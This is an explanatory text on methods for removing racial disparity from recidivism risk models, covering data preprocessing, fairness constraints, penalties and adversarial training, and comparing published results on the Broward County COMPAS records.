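In the later steps of the chain, the developer needs a percentile among people who match on race and several adjusted features. Too few records match on all of them to find the percentile by counting, so the developer must estimate it with a conditional model, a regression that estimates the feature's whole distribution for any combination of race and adjusted features.

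Johndrow and Lum used different models for different features. They didn't need a model for ages, because they could read the percentiles for each race directly from the data. For prior arrests and other juvenile charges, they used a zero-inflated negative binomial regression, which allows for many people with no arrests and a few with very long records. They used a simpler count model for juvenile felonies and misdemeanours, and logistic regression for sex.

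If one of these models is wrong, the adjusted data still contain information about race. Suppose the first two columns below show the true average number of prior arrests, and each group has as many young people as older people. The groups differ only among the young, but the developer uses a model with the same racial gap at every age. The estimated gap is the average, one arrest, so the adjustment subtracts half an arrest from everyone in group A and adds half to everyone in group B.

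| | A, recorded | B, recorded | A, adjusted | B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Older | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Everyone | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |

The overall averages now match, so a check that compares only averages would find no problem. But among young people group A still has more adjusted arrests, and among older people group B now has more. A random forest can detect this pattern by combining age with arrests. If arrests predict rearrest more strongly for the young, the forest will tend to give group A higher scores.

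Several checks can catch such errors, with different reach:

- **Even percentiles.** If a conditional model is right, a tenth of each racial group should fall in each tenth of the estimated percentiles. Lum and Johndrow (2016), in *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms*, a short first version of the study, tested this formally, and one of the models for juvenile records failed. In the later version, plots by race looked approximately even for every feature. Running the check separately for young and older people would expose the error in the table.
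- **Pairwise association.** Johndrow and Lum calculated Cramér's V, a measure that runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, for every pair of variables. Most values fell to nearly zero. This check looks at two variables at a time, so it can miss race hidden in a combination of three.
- **Predicting race.** Feldman and colleagues train a classifier to guess the protected attribute from all the other features at once. They score it by its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates in the two groups. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing.

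Predicting race is the most demanding of these checks, and it also limits how large a disparity any later model can produce. Feldman and colleagues use the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, which treats a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is at most 80% of another's. Suppose a risk model labels 60% of Black defendants and 75% of white defendants low risk, which just meets that definition. Guessing "white" for every low-risk label and "Black" for every high-risk label would then be wrong for 60% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants, a balanced error rate of 42.5%.

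If even the best classifier cannot predict race from these features with an error as low as 42.5%, no model that uses them and labels 60% of Black defendants low risk can break the four-fifths rule. In general the threshold is 1/2 − β/8, where β is the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes. A weak classifier's failure to predict race proves little, so an auditor should try several strong ones on records that were not used to fit the adjustment.

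Johndrow and Lum advise against automating the conditional models and recommend repeating the checks while a tool is in use, since the links between race and the features can change. Johndrow told the online publication Knowledge at Wharton that passing the tests does not guarantee that all information about race has been removed. He also said that the method can handle about a dozen predictors, but that scaling it to hundreds or thousands remained future work. That limit would be an obstacle for a tool with as many inputs as COMPAS.

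### Averaging over fifty datasets

Because the draws are random, a single adjusted dataset gives some people a lucky or unlucky value. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), which tried a randomised preprocessor on COMPAS data, notes that a loan applicant could get a different prediction by applying again.

Johndrow and Lum reduce the role of chance by repeating the whole adjustment 50 times and averaging each person's predictions. The group A defendant with four arrests would have three arrests in about 42 of the adjusted datasets and two in about eight. Statisticians who use similar methods to fill in missing data often make ten copies of the dataset, but Johndrow and Lum made more to limit the effect of the random draws on any one person.

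Averaging can undo the correction, because the proof applies to each adjusted dataset separately and not to the average. In the earlier example, two thirds of one group and one third of the other have a yes/no feature. If the score is 1 for people with the feature and 0 for people without it, then after many draws, people in the first group average 0.75 if they really have the feature and 0 if they do not. In the second group, the averages are 1 and 0.25. The mean score is 0.5 in both groups, as it should be, but a high-risk cutoff of 0.5 flags two thirds of the first group and one third of the second, the same as with no correction.

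The effect should be much smaller with several features and many possible values. An agency that averages should still compare the final high-risk shares by race.

### Results in Broward County

Johndrow and Lum retrained their random forest on the adjusted Broward data. The distributions of predicted risk, which had differed sharply by race, became nearly identical. AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.71 after the adjustment, but in the 2016 version of the paper it rose from 0.71 to 0.72, so any loss of accuracy was too small to measure reliably. Northpointe's own scores had an AUC of 0.70 on these data.

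The effects on each group were much larger. The 2017 preprint and the version published in 2019 give different figures, but every change in the table has the same direction in both. A predicted probability above one half counts as high risk.

| Before and after adjustment | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, 2017 | 24% to 18% | 13% to 22% | 12% to 19% |
| False positive rate, 2019 | 28% to 23% | 14% to 28% | 15% to 28% |
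| Predictive value of "high risk", 2017 | 71% to 75% | 67% to 63% | 66% to 65% |
| Predictive value of "high risk", 2019 | 71% to 73% | 64% to 54% | 65% to 58% |
| Share labelled high risk, 2019 | 47% to 40% | 25% to 39% | 27% to 42% |

The adjustment came close to its goal of equalizing the share of each group labelled high risk. It narrowed the gap in false positive rates but reversed its direction, so that white and Hispanic defendants had the higher rates. Some reversal is expected because a smaller share of white defendants had a new arrest, so when the model flags equal shares of each group, more of the white defendants it flags will be flagged wrongly. In the published version, the false positive rate for white defendants doubled.

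The other error rate, the share of rearrested people whom the model had labelled low risk, became more equal between Black and white defendants. The published counts imply that it rose from about 38% to 44% for Black defendants and fell from about 58% to 45% for white defendants.

These changes made the labels' predictive value less equal across races. In the published results, the gap in rearrest rates between Black and white defendants labelled high risk grew from 7 percentage points to 19. A judge who reads "high risk" the same way for everyone would now overestimate the recorded risk of white defendants relative to Black defendants. Low-risk labels also diverged, with 62% of Black defendants given that label having no new arrest, compared with 72% of white and 79% of Hispanic defendants.

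AUC did not reflect any of this because it summarises a single ranking of everyone. Age and criminal record vary a great deal within each race, and the adjustment keeps most of that variation. Accuracy within each group also changed little, because gains in one type of correct prediction offset losses in the other. Among Black defendants, for instance, the model flagged fewer of the people who were later rearrested but cleared more of those who were not.

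Johndrow and Lum give these accuracy measures little weight because the measures rely on recorded arrests. Some of the additional white people counted as "false positives" may have reoffended without being arrested, but nobody knows how many.

### The case for cleaning the data first

The best practical argument for preprocessing is that one adjusted dataset can serve many developers. Johndrow and Lum imagine an agency that holds the race data, makes the adjustment and releases only the adjusted files. Developers would build whatever models they like and send back the parameters. The agency would then apply the same adjustment to each new arrestee's data before calculating a score.

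This arrangement makes one office responsible for the correction, instead of relying on every vendor to get it right. It works with new types of model that nobody has learned to constrain during training. It also protects against a vendor who wants to discriminate, since the vendor neither receives race nor can infer it from the features. All of this assumes that the adjustment has made the features independent of race.

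Setting a separate high-risk cutoff for each racial group could also equalize the shares labelled high risk, but Johndrow and Lum object that this does not produce a dataset others can use. The method also works poorly when the protected attribute is continuous, such as parental income, or when combining several attributes leaves very few people in some groups.

The other main argument comes from Johndrow and Lum, who prefer parity because it does not depend on the recorded outcome. If police data exaggerate the difference in reoffending between two groups, the exaggeration cannot make the scores differ between those groups.

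Bias in arrest records can still affect scores within a racial group. The model learns from recorded arrests which people of the same race are riskier, and Johndrow and Lum acknowledge that this implicitly assumes rearrest is an unbiased measure of reoffending within each race. That assumption fails if police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Their method could adjust for neighbourhood as well as race, but the agency would have to know that neighbourhood mattered and have the data.

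Parity can also hide poor predictions for one group. If steady employment lowered risk in one group and raised it in another, a model could give both groups the same distribution of scores while ranking the people in one of them almost in reverse order of risk. Johndrow and Lum think this is unlikely with well-established risk factors, and comparing accuracy by race would reveal the problem.

Agencies that find full adjustment too drastic can adjust only the features that come from a possibly biased process, such as prior arrests, and leave objective ones, such as age, as recorded. This changes less of each file, but it no longer guarantees independence from race, because age is also associated with race in the Broward data.

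### Other ways to change the inputs

In optimized preprocessing, which Flavio Calmon and colleagues proposed in 2017, the developer sets one limit on how far outcomes may depend on the protected attribute and another on how much any one person's record may change. An optimisation program then finds the randomised changes that meet both limits and distort the overall data least. The limit on individual changes is useful in a court setting, where a developer could, for example, heavily penalise changing a person's record from no prior arrests to several. But the method can change the recorded outcome as well as the features, so some people who had no new arrest may enter the training data as rearrested.

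Learned representations depart further from the data recorded in the file. A training procedure replaces the features with new variables meant to keep what is useful for prediction while revealing little about the protected attribute. These variables may not correspond to anything a person could look up. Feldman and colleagues compared their repair with one such method, by Zemel and colleagues, and found theirs more accurate at the same level of fairness on the income and credit data. Some of that advantage may have come from how they configured their classifiers.

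Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Johndrow and Lum's map for a single feature is a simple case of it. Berk and his co-authors transform the features jointly and choose a different target. They train the model on white defendants only, then move Black defendants' features to match the white distribution, so that the model treats Black defendants as if they were white. White defendants' features stay as recorded. This avoids raising white defendants' scores to meet an average, which caused the extra false alarms in Broward, but it makes the white group the standard for everyone.

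All these methods remove racial differences whether or not they reflect real differences in behaviour. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, try to remove only the differences that don't. They aim to give the same average score to Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. This is close to equalized odds, and it allows overall average scores to differ between the two groups if their behaviour does.

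They use a regression to estimate, for each feature, the gap between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested if released. They then subtract that gap from every Black defendant's value. Suppose Black defendants are 8 percentage points more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential. For a Black defendant, a conviction would count as 0.92 instead of 1, and no conviction would count as −0.08 instead of 0. Any linear model that uses the adjusted features then meets the target.

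Nobody observes how detained people would have behaved if released. Arnold and his co-authors solve this by using data from New York City courts, where a rota assigns bail judges to cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. As a judge's release rate rises, the misconduct rate among the people that judge releases gets closer to the rate for all defendants. The researchers measure this trend across 265 judges, some of whom released more than 85% of defendants, and extend it to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

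They applied the method to 567,687 cases from 2008 to 2013, with 12 features covering age, sex, current charge and criminal history. A conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points (about 8%) higher than those of white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The adjustment eliminated this gap by construction. It also cut the mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, by 12.1%.

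Correcting for the missing outcomes of detained people reduced the error by about 12.5% on its own, and adjusting the features to remove the racial gap raised it again only slightly. Arnold and colleagues call the combination of higher accuracy and no racial gap a rare "free lunch", but the gain in accuracy came from the correction for missing outcomes.

Unlike Johndrow and Lum's method, this one depends on unbiased outcome data. If police rearrest Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, the estimates of misconduct potential will be skewed, and so will the adjustment. The researchers also ran the analysis on failure to appear alone, which depends less on police decisions. The conventional model still showed a gap, of 1.1 percentage points, and the adjustment again removed it.

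Few jurisdictions have New York's combination of many judges and near-random assignment. When the researchers ignored the missing outcomes and used only released defendants, the remaining gap was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. An agency without New York's conditions could still use the adjustment, but it would lose the gain in accuracy. It would still need each defendant's race when scoring them, which is why the researchers describe the legal standing of their algorithms as unclear. They also built a version that constrains the model's weights instead of changing the features, and its accuracy was similar.

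## Correcting for race during training with the features unchanged

Arnold and colleagues' second version debiases the model during training by constraining its weights. The developer changes what counts as a good fit, so that training can select a slightly less accurate rule if its racial disparity is smaller.

Ordinary training searches for the weights that minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions match the outcomes. For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693, and a perfect model has a loss of zero. In-training debiasing adds a limit on disparity, or a penalty for it, to this search.

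### Limiting the covariance between race and the score

The most direct method limits how closely the scores may track race. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, worked this out for logistic regression and other classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary. Each person has a signed distance *d* from the boundary, positive on the high-risk side and negative on the low-risk side. In logistic regression, *d* is the weighted sum of the person's features, which is also the log odds of a new arrest. Training minimises the usual loss subject to

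−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ) ≤ c

Here *z* is 1 for one racial group and 0 for the other, z̄ is its average, and *N* is the number of people. The middle expression is the covariance between race and distance. It equals *q*(1 − *q*) times the difference between the groups' average distances, where *q* is one group's share of the data. If 59% of the people are Black and 41% are white, *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.242, so setting *c* to 0.024 lets the groups' average log odds differ by up to about 0.1.

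In a logistic model, this limit directly constrains the weights. Suppose Black defendants on average have two more prior arrests than white defendants and are four years younger. With a weight of 0.10 per arrest and −0.05 per year of age, each feature adds 0.20 to the gap in average log odds. To cut the total from 0.40 to 0.10, training must shrink these weights or change the weights on other features to offset their effect.

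Zafar and colleagues wanted to limit the ratio between the groups' high-risk shares, as the four-fifths rule does, but that ratio is hard to optimise because it changes only when someone crosses the boundary. They limited the covariance instead, which changes smoothly and is a convex function of the weights, so a standard solver can find the best solution.

Two groups with the same average log odds can still be labeled high risk at different rates. Suppose half of group A has log odds of +1 and half has −1, while a quarter of group B has +3 and the rest have −1. Both groups average zero, but a cutoff at zero labels 50% of group A high risk and only 25% of group B. The developer therefore has to check the rate of high-risk labels in each group as well as the covariance.

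Zafar and colleagues also reverse the problem. The developer sets the largest acceptable increase in the loss, say 5%, and training finds the smallest covariance possible within that limit. A finer version applies the limit to chosen individuals, to stop the correction from turning a favourable decision into an unfavourable one. In a risk tool, this could keep people whom the uncorrected model rates low risk from moving to high risk.

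To equalize error rates, *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) replaces the distance *d* with min(0, *y·d*), where *y* is +1 for a new arrest and −1 for none. This value is zero for everyone the model classifies correctly, and for everyone else it measures how far they are on the wrong side of the boundary. To target false positives, the developer counts only people with no new arrest.

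The error-rate version is no longer convex, so it needs a more specialised solver. It also seems to have been only partly effective on the Broward data. Wadsworth and colleagues report that it left gaps between Black and white defendants of 3 percentage points in false positive rates and 11 in false negative rates.

### Turning a ratio of error rates into a penalty

A developer can also add a fairness penalty to the loss instead of setting a limit. Jain, Huber and Elmasri (2021), in *Increasing Fairness in Predictions Using Bias Parity Score Based Loss Function Regularization*, base this penalty on a *bias parity score*, which is the smaller of two groups' rates divided by the larger and multiplied by 100, so equal rates give a score of 100. The false positive rates for COMPAS in ProPublica's data, 45% and 23%, give a score of 52.

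With the score written as a fraction, the training objective becomes

total loss = cross-entropy + α (1 − parity score)^k

The weight α sets the importance of parity. The power *k* reduces the penalty for small disparities relative to large ones. A developer can add several such terms, for example one for false positives and one for false negatives.

A neural network learns in small steps, so the penalty has to change smoothly with the weights. True error rates jump whenever someone's label changes. Jain and colleagues therefore replace the labels with predicted probabilities. Their smooth version of a group's false positive rate is

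(sum of predicted probabilities for members with no new conviction) / (sum of predicted probabilities for all members)

This denominator is wrong for a false positive rate, which divides by the number of people with no new conviction. The printed ratio is the share of a group's predicted risk that falls on people with no new conviction, a smooth version of one minus predictive value. COMPAS scores 52 for parity of false positive rates but 91 for parity in the share of high-risk labels that proved wrong. White defendants do worse on the second measure, at 41% against 37%, so penalizing differences in that measure could leave the gap in false positive rates unchanged or widen it.

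The main experiment used 156,702 records of people released from Florida prisons between 2004 and 2008. The outcome was whether a person was convicted again within three years, and 46% of the Black people and 34% of the white people were. Jain and colleagues kept race out of the features, raised α from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. Parity scores started between 70 and 80 and improved as soon as they added a penalty, while accuracy fell only gradually from about 65%.

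With the false positive penalty alone and *k* = 1, the parity score for actual false positive rates began to fall once α passed 0.2. The penalty term kept shrinking, so a developer who watched only the training loss would have thought the model was getting fairer. Jain and colleagues attribute the falling score to the gap between probabilities and predicted labels. Suppose training lowers one person's probability from 0.4 to 0.1 and another's from 0.51 to 0.49, and only the second person has a new conviction. The penalty shrinks, but the first person's predicted label stays the same and the second person's changes from right to wrong. The wrong denominator may be another cause, if the experiments used the formula as printed.

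Raising the power *k* to 3 delayed the reversal and seemed to work best, though it needed a larger α. A power of 4 did not reach the same level of fairness. Jain and colleagues also tried passing each probability through an S-shaped curve to imitate a cutoff. The penalty then followed measured fairness more closely, but accuracy fell further and training became unstable. The printed curve imitates a cutoff poorly because it turns probabilities of 0 and 1 into 0.38 and 0.62, so a steeper one would be worth trying.

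On a second dataset of about 442,000 records from people released in 15 states in 1994, parity scores were already near 90. The penalty still improved the rate it targeted, but other rates became less equal.

Chatzistamatis, Tsekouras and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to gender in *A Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Model for Recidivism Prediction*. They trained neural networks on 4,940 Bulgarian, 12,422 Greek and 4,418 Portuguese records, with a penalty on the squared gaps in false positives and false negatives between men and women. They report that every uncorrected model was biased against women, and that the correction substantially reduced this bias but moderately lowered accuracy.

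The evidence covers three countries but is limited, because the Portuguese records are synthetic and the Bulgarian outcome is the authorities' own risk rating rather than an actual return to prison.

The denominator is also a problem in Chatzistamatis and colleagues' penalty, which divides each group's false positives by everyone in the group rather than only those who did not reoffend. The result therefore depends partly on how many members reoffend. If a tool wrongly flagged 18% of all Black defendants and 18% of all white defendants in Broward County, the penalty would be zero, even though the false positive rates would be 37% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants.

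### Training against an adversary

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train a predictor and an adversary together. The adversary learns to guess the protected attribute from the predictor's scores, and the predictor learns to adjust the scores to prevent this. For statistical parity, the adversary receives only the score. For equalized odds, it also receives the true outcome, so the correction removes only the information about race that the outcome does not contain.

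Cross-entropy gives a benchmark for success. If 59% of the people are Black and 41% are white, an adversary with no useful information does best by giving everyone a 59% chance of being Black. Its loss is then

−0.59 ln(0.59) − 0.41 ln(0.41) = 0.677

If even the best possible adversary cannot get below 0.677, the scores are independent of race and the model satisfies statistical parity. A weak adversary's failure to do so proves much less. For instance, an adversary that can detect only straight-line relationships would miss a group whose scores cluster at both extremes.

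Wadsworth and colleagues applied a simplified version to recidivism. Their predictor minimises

L = L_y − α L_d

where L_y is the predictor's loss on recidivism and L_d is the adversary's loss on race. Training alternates between the two models, with the adversary changing its weights to lower L_d and the predictor changing its own to lower L. (The paper names L_y as the adversary's loss at one point, evidently a slip for L_d.)

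This hypothetical example compares two possible predictors at one step of training. Predictor A is more accurate than Predictor B, but A's scores reveal race and B's do not.

| | L_y | L_d | L with α = 1 | L with α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Predictor B | 0.63 | 0.677 | −0.047 | 0.427 |

Training favours B when α = 1, because B's total is lower, but favours A when α = 0.3. The switch comes at an α of about 0.39, where the extra 0.03 of prediction loss equals α times the 0.077 gain in hiding race. α therefore sets how much accuracy training will give up to reduce disparity.

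Zhang and colleagues' original version has another safeguard. A step that improves the main prediction can also make race easier to predict. Their update removes the part of the step that would affect the adversary's loss and then adds a push to raise that loss:

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α ∇L_A

L_P and L_A are the predictor's and adversary's losses, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the predictor's weights. Wadsworth and colleagues left out the middle term.

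Zhang and colleagues tested their method on census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. Before the correction, the false positive rate was 2.5% for women and 9.2% for men, and afterwards it was 6.5% and 7.0%. The gap in false negative rates shrank from about 8 percentage points to 1, and overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

### Results on the Broward records

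Wadsworth and colleagues used 8,230 Broward records for training and 2,213 for testing, all from Black or white defendants in the 59/41 ratio above. Their predictor had two hidden layers of 256 units each, and the adversary had one layer of 100. They set α to 1. The adversary's only input was the predictor's score, so they were training for statistical parity.

| Test result | COMPAS | Uncorrected network | Adversarial network |
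|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in share labelled high risk | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gap in false negative rates | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The correction nearly closed all three gaps and lowered AUC by only 0.02. The share of labels that were correct stayed at 70%.

Statistical parity and equalized odds conflict when rearrest rates differ between groups, but the conflict is mild for a model of modest accuracy, which is why one model could come close to both. If error rates are equal across groups, the gap in high-risk shares equals the gap in rearrest rates multiplied by the difference between the model's true positive and false positive rates. With the 12-point gap in Broward rearrest rates and a 40-point difference between the model's rates, the high-risk shares would differ by about 5 points. A more accurate model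 would have a larger gap, so it could not come as close to meeting both criteria.

The exact size of the remaining gaps is uncertain. With about 1,300 Black and 900 white people in the test set, the standard error of a gap in high-risk shares is roughly 2 percentage points. The paper gives results for one chosen model, not the spread over repeated runs, and doesn't mention setting aside separate records for tuning. If the researchers tuned on the test records, the results will look somewhat better than they would for new people. The drop from 21 points to 2 is still far too large to be noise.

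The adversarial model was slightly less well calibrated than COMPAS, most visibly around the 0.5 cutoff for predicting a new arrest. Closing the other gaps is expected to reduce calibration somewhat.

Wadsworth and colleagues also describe two people. A 55-year-old Black man with one prior offence had a COMPAS score of 8 out of 10, but the adversarial model gave him a 5% risk, and he had no new charges. A 27-year-old white man with 13 priors had a COMPAS score of 5, but the adversarial model gave him an 84% risk, and he went on to face six new charges. These are vivid examples in favour of the adversarial model over COMPAS, but they are little evidence of the adversary's effect, because the paper does not give the uncorrected network's scores for the same two people.

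Wadsworth and colleagues present their method as an alternative to Johndrow and Lum's because it aims for an unbiased output instead of unbiased inputs. They do not claim that this makes a score easier to explain. They compared how much the two networks relied on each feature, but used the comparison to suggest where the original bias came from.

### Reweighting people over repeated fits

Adversaries and smooth penalties suit neural networks, but many risk tools are simpler models. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, designed a method that works with any training routine that accepts a weight for each person. It turns one fairness problem into a series of ordinary fits:

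1. Fit the model with equal weights and measure the disparity.
2. Raise the cost of high-risk labels for the group that receives too many of them, and lower it for the other group.
3. Fit the model again with the new costs, measure the disparity, and adjust the costs.
4. Repeat until further changes bring almost no improvement.

For statistical parity, the cost changes must balance across the whole dataset. With the 59/41 split, adding 0.20 to the cost of labelling a Black defendant high risk means subtracting about 0.29 from the cost for a white defendant. A wrong label normally costs 1 for everyone. With these changes, the costs are as follows.

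| Person in the training data | Cost of a wrong label |
|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 1.20 |
| Black, new arrest | 0.80 |
| White, no new arrest | 0.71 |
| White, new arrest | 1.29 |

The next fit therefore penalizes false alarms for Black defendants and missed arrests for white defendants more heavily. For equalized odds, the method adjusts these penalties separately for people with and without a new arrest.

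A large enough correction also changes, in effect, the outcome that the model learns from. If the reduction for white defendants exceeds 1, labeling them high risk carries a smaller penalty than labeling them low risk, even when they had no new arrest. The model is then trained as if those defendants had been arrested again, though their features stay as recorded.

The main version of the method keeps the model from each fit and picks one at random for every prediction. Mixing models can give a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than any single model. Like other randomised corrections, the method is awkward to defend in court, and it can pass the recomputation test only if the software records which model it picked.

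Agarwal and colleagues offer a single-model alternative that tries a grid of changes to the error penalties and keeps the best result. In their tests it performed almost as well on new data. But the grid grows quickly with the number of groups. With two racial groups, the search has one dimension for statistical parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups it has three and six, which they consider too much computation.

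The method is guaranteed to find the most accurate mixture of models that meets the fairness limit, to within sampling error and a small optimisation error. Sampling error is larger for smaller groups, so the guarantee is weaker for Hispanic defendants in a county that has few of them. The method cannot enforce calibration or equal predictive value, because both compare people who receive the same prediction, and who those people are changes each time the model is refitted.

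Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including 7,918 COMPAS records of Black and white defendants. It greatly reduced disparity with little loss of accuracy on most of the datasets, and it generally matched or beat the preprocessing and output adjustments they compared it with.

### When training becomes unstable

A logistic model trained with a covariance limit has one best solution, which a standard solver can find. Adversarial training is not guaranteed to find a best solution because it changes two models at once. The proof that it works relies on assumptions that most neural networks do not meet, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

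Training can be unstable partly because the adversary's loss has no upper limit. If the adversary has learned to give people with high scores a 90% chance of being Black, the predictor can lower its own total loss by giving high scores mainly to white defendants. Each of them adds −ln(0.1), or 2.3, to the adversary's loss, compared with 0.677 if it had guessed. The scores still reveal race, but in the opposite direction. Once the adversary catches up, the predictor can switch back, and the cycle may repeat.

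Zhang and colleagues describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy". Their early models often ended up closer to statistical parity than to their goal of equalized odds. They got better results by increasing α with the square root of the number of training steps while making each step smaller. Chatzistamatis and colleagues similarly phase in their penalty so that it does not disrupt early training.

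Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, the guide to an open-source version of the method, lists several ways training can fail. In mode collapse, the predictor gives nearly everyone the same answer, which hides the protected attribute but makes the predictions useless. In divergence, the weights reach extreme values. If the adversary becomes too accurate, the predictor can also receive almost no signal about how to improve.

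The guide's example shows how much tuning can matter. It uses census income data, and the goal is to give men and women equal shares of one predicted label. With basic settings, 98% of women and 48% of men received that label. After tuning, 74% of women and 87% of men did, so the gap fell from 49 percentage points to 13, still above the target of 3. Fairlearn recommends small steps, a single hidden layer for some tabular data, and frequent checks on accuracy and disparity. The example runs these checks on the test records, which is fine for a demonstration, but a court tool needs separate records for them.

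Adversarial training can still be unstable when one network predicts both the outcome and the protected attribute. In *One-Network Adversarial Fairness*, Adel, Valera and colleagues (2019) add a hidden layer that feeds two branches, one for each prediction. During training, they reverse the signal from the attribute branch, so the shared layer loses information about that attribute. This avoids two competing networks, but they still had to fill each training batch with dissimilar people to guard against mode collapse. Wadsworth and colleagues also tried connecting their adversary to a hidden layer, but this version was less stable than the one that used the score, and no more effective.

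### Choosing the penalty weight

A penalty weight is hard to interpret outside the model that uses it. An α of 1 in Wadsworth and colleagues' adversarial loss is not comparable to an α of 1 in Jain and colleagues' penalty, and a judge can't tell from either how large a disparity remains. A limit on the disparity is easier to discuss, because someone can propose that the share of people rated high-risk differ by no more than 4 percentage points between racial groups.

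*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard information sheets for bias corrections, notes that in the grid version of Agarwal and colleagues' method, two groups can differ by up to twice the tolerance the developer enters. This is because the method compares each group with the overall average rather than with the other groups. A tolerance of 0.02 lets one group be 2 percentage points above the average and another 2 points below, so it holds the groups within 4 points of each other.

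Zafar and colleagues point out that the constraint in their method can be rewritten as a penalty, so a developer can search over penalty weights and still report the result as a disparity. A sound procedure is to fix the fairness criterion and the largest acceptable disparity before training models over a range of weights, with several random starts for each. The developer would then compare the models on records kept out of training, using the actual labels rather than the smooth penalty. The best choice is usually the most accurate model that stays within the limit on nearly every run. A final test on records not used for training or comparison gives the figures to publish.

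Whether to prioritize hiding race or preserving accuracy is a policy decision. Wadsworth and colleagues put hiding race first when tuning α. Zafar and colleagues' reversed version fixes the acceptable loss of accuracy first, then reduces the disparity as far as possible. An agency will struggle to explain the correction if it doesn't know which order its vendor followed.

### Race in training but not in scoring

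All these methods can score people without knowing their race, provided the developer leaves race out of the features.

In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the protected attribute was one of the inputs. An ordinary model gave it a weight of +0.7. After adversarial training the weight was −0.6, which cancelled the information about the attribute in the other feature. A risk tool built this way would subtract points for membership of one racial group, so it would face the same legal objection as preprocessing.

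Published results do not always show how well a method works when it scores people without using race. Agarwal and colleagues included the protected attribute among the features so that every method they compared had the same information. Chatzistamatis and colleagues list gender among the inputs for all three countries. Jain and colleagues withheld race, so their Florida results are better evidence of how a tool that cannot use race would perform.

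Because the model doesn't use race to score people, the correction depends entirely on how the other features were related to race in the training data. If policing changes or another county adopts the tool, the disparity can return even if the model's weights stay the same. Fixing this requires retraining with race data for the new population, and a developer who deleted the original race file, as EU rules require, will have to collect that data from scratch.

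## How the two approaches compare on accuracy and disparity

Preprocessing and in-training debiasing can each shrink a racial gap with little loss of accuracy, but most of the evidence comes from researchers testing their own method. Farayola, Tal and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of correction on the same records in *A fairness-focused approach to recidivism prediction*. Neither kind was consistently better, and several corrections increased the disparity.

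### Four corrections on the same records

The researchers used 5,278 Broward records, all from Black or white defendants, and a second dataset from Catalonia. They trained on 70% of the people, tested on the rest, and repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds.

They tried two preprocessing methods. The disparate impact remover is Feldman and colleagues' quantile repair, applied here at full strength. Reweighing leaves every feature as recorded but gives each training record a weight, so that race and rearrest are unrelated in the weighted data. In ProPublica's counts, 1,901 Black defendants had a new arrest, but only 1,723 would have had one if both groups shared the overall rate. Each rearrested Black defendant therefore gets a weight of 1,723/1,901, or 0.91, while each rearrested white defendant gets 1.18. Reweighing is preprocessing because it comes before training,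 but the model still receives the five prior arrests in the defendant's file.

The in-training methods were an adversarial neural network and exponentiated gradient, the main version of Agarwal and colleagues' repeated-fitting method. Exponentiated gradient used logistic regression, with statistical parity as its fairness goal. The table shows the gaps between Black and white defendants in the Broward data, in percentage points.

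| Correction, Broward | Share labelled high risk | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 2.5 (probably 25) | 18.0 | 68% |
| Reweighing | 9.7 | 9.4 | 3.1 | 66% |
| Disparate impact remover | 28.4 | 28.1 | 21.1 | 67% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 3.6 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 67% |
| Adversarial network | 5.3 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 66% |

The true positive gap of 2.5 points in the first row must be wrong, because it is inconsistent with the other reported gaps. The gap in high-risk shares equals a weighted average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, plus the gap in rearrest rates multiplied by the difference between the model's true and false positive rates. With true and false positive gaps of 2.5 and 18 points, the gap in high-risk shares could not exceed about 23 points, even if the model separated the two outcomes perfectly, yet the reported figure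 is 25. A true positive gap of 25 points would give about 26, which is close to that figure. The correction matters because a reader who accepts the 2.5 will conclude that all four methods made the true positive gap worse.

The two in-training methods came closest to statistical parity, which was their target. Reweighing left a larger gap in the shares rated high-risk but the smallest gap in false positive rates. If the baseline figure is a misprint, the remover increased the disparity on every measure.

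The paper's discussion describes the remover as more effective on the Broward data, but its own results contradict this. One likely reason for the failure is that Farayola and colleagues reduced age to three bands, and sex and charge severity to two values each. Quantile repair works poorly on features with so few values. The model may also have had access to race after the repair, which could have let it restore some of the difference that the repair removed. Neither problem would apply to Johndrow and Lum's method, which breaks ties at random and withholds race from the model. The remover's failure is therefore weak evidence against preprocessing in general.

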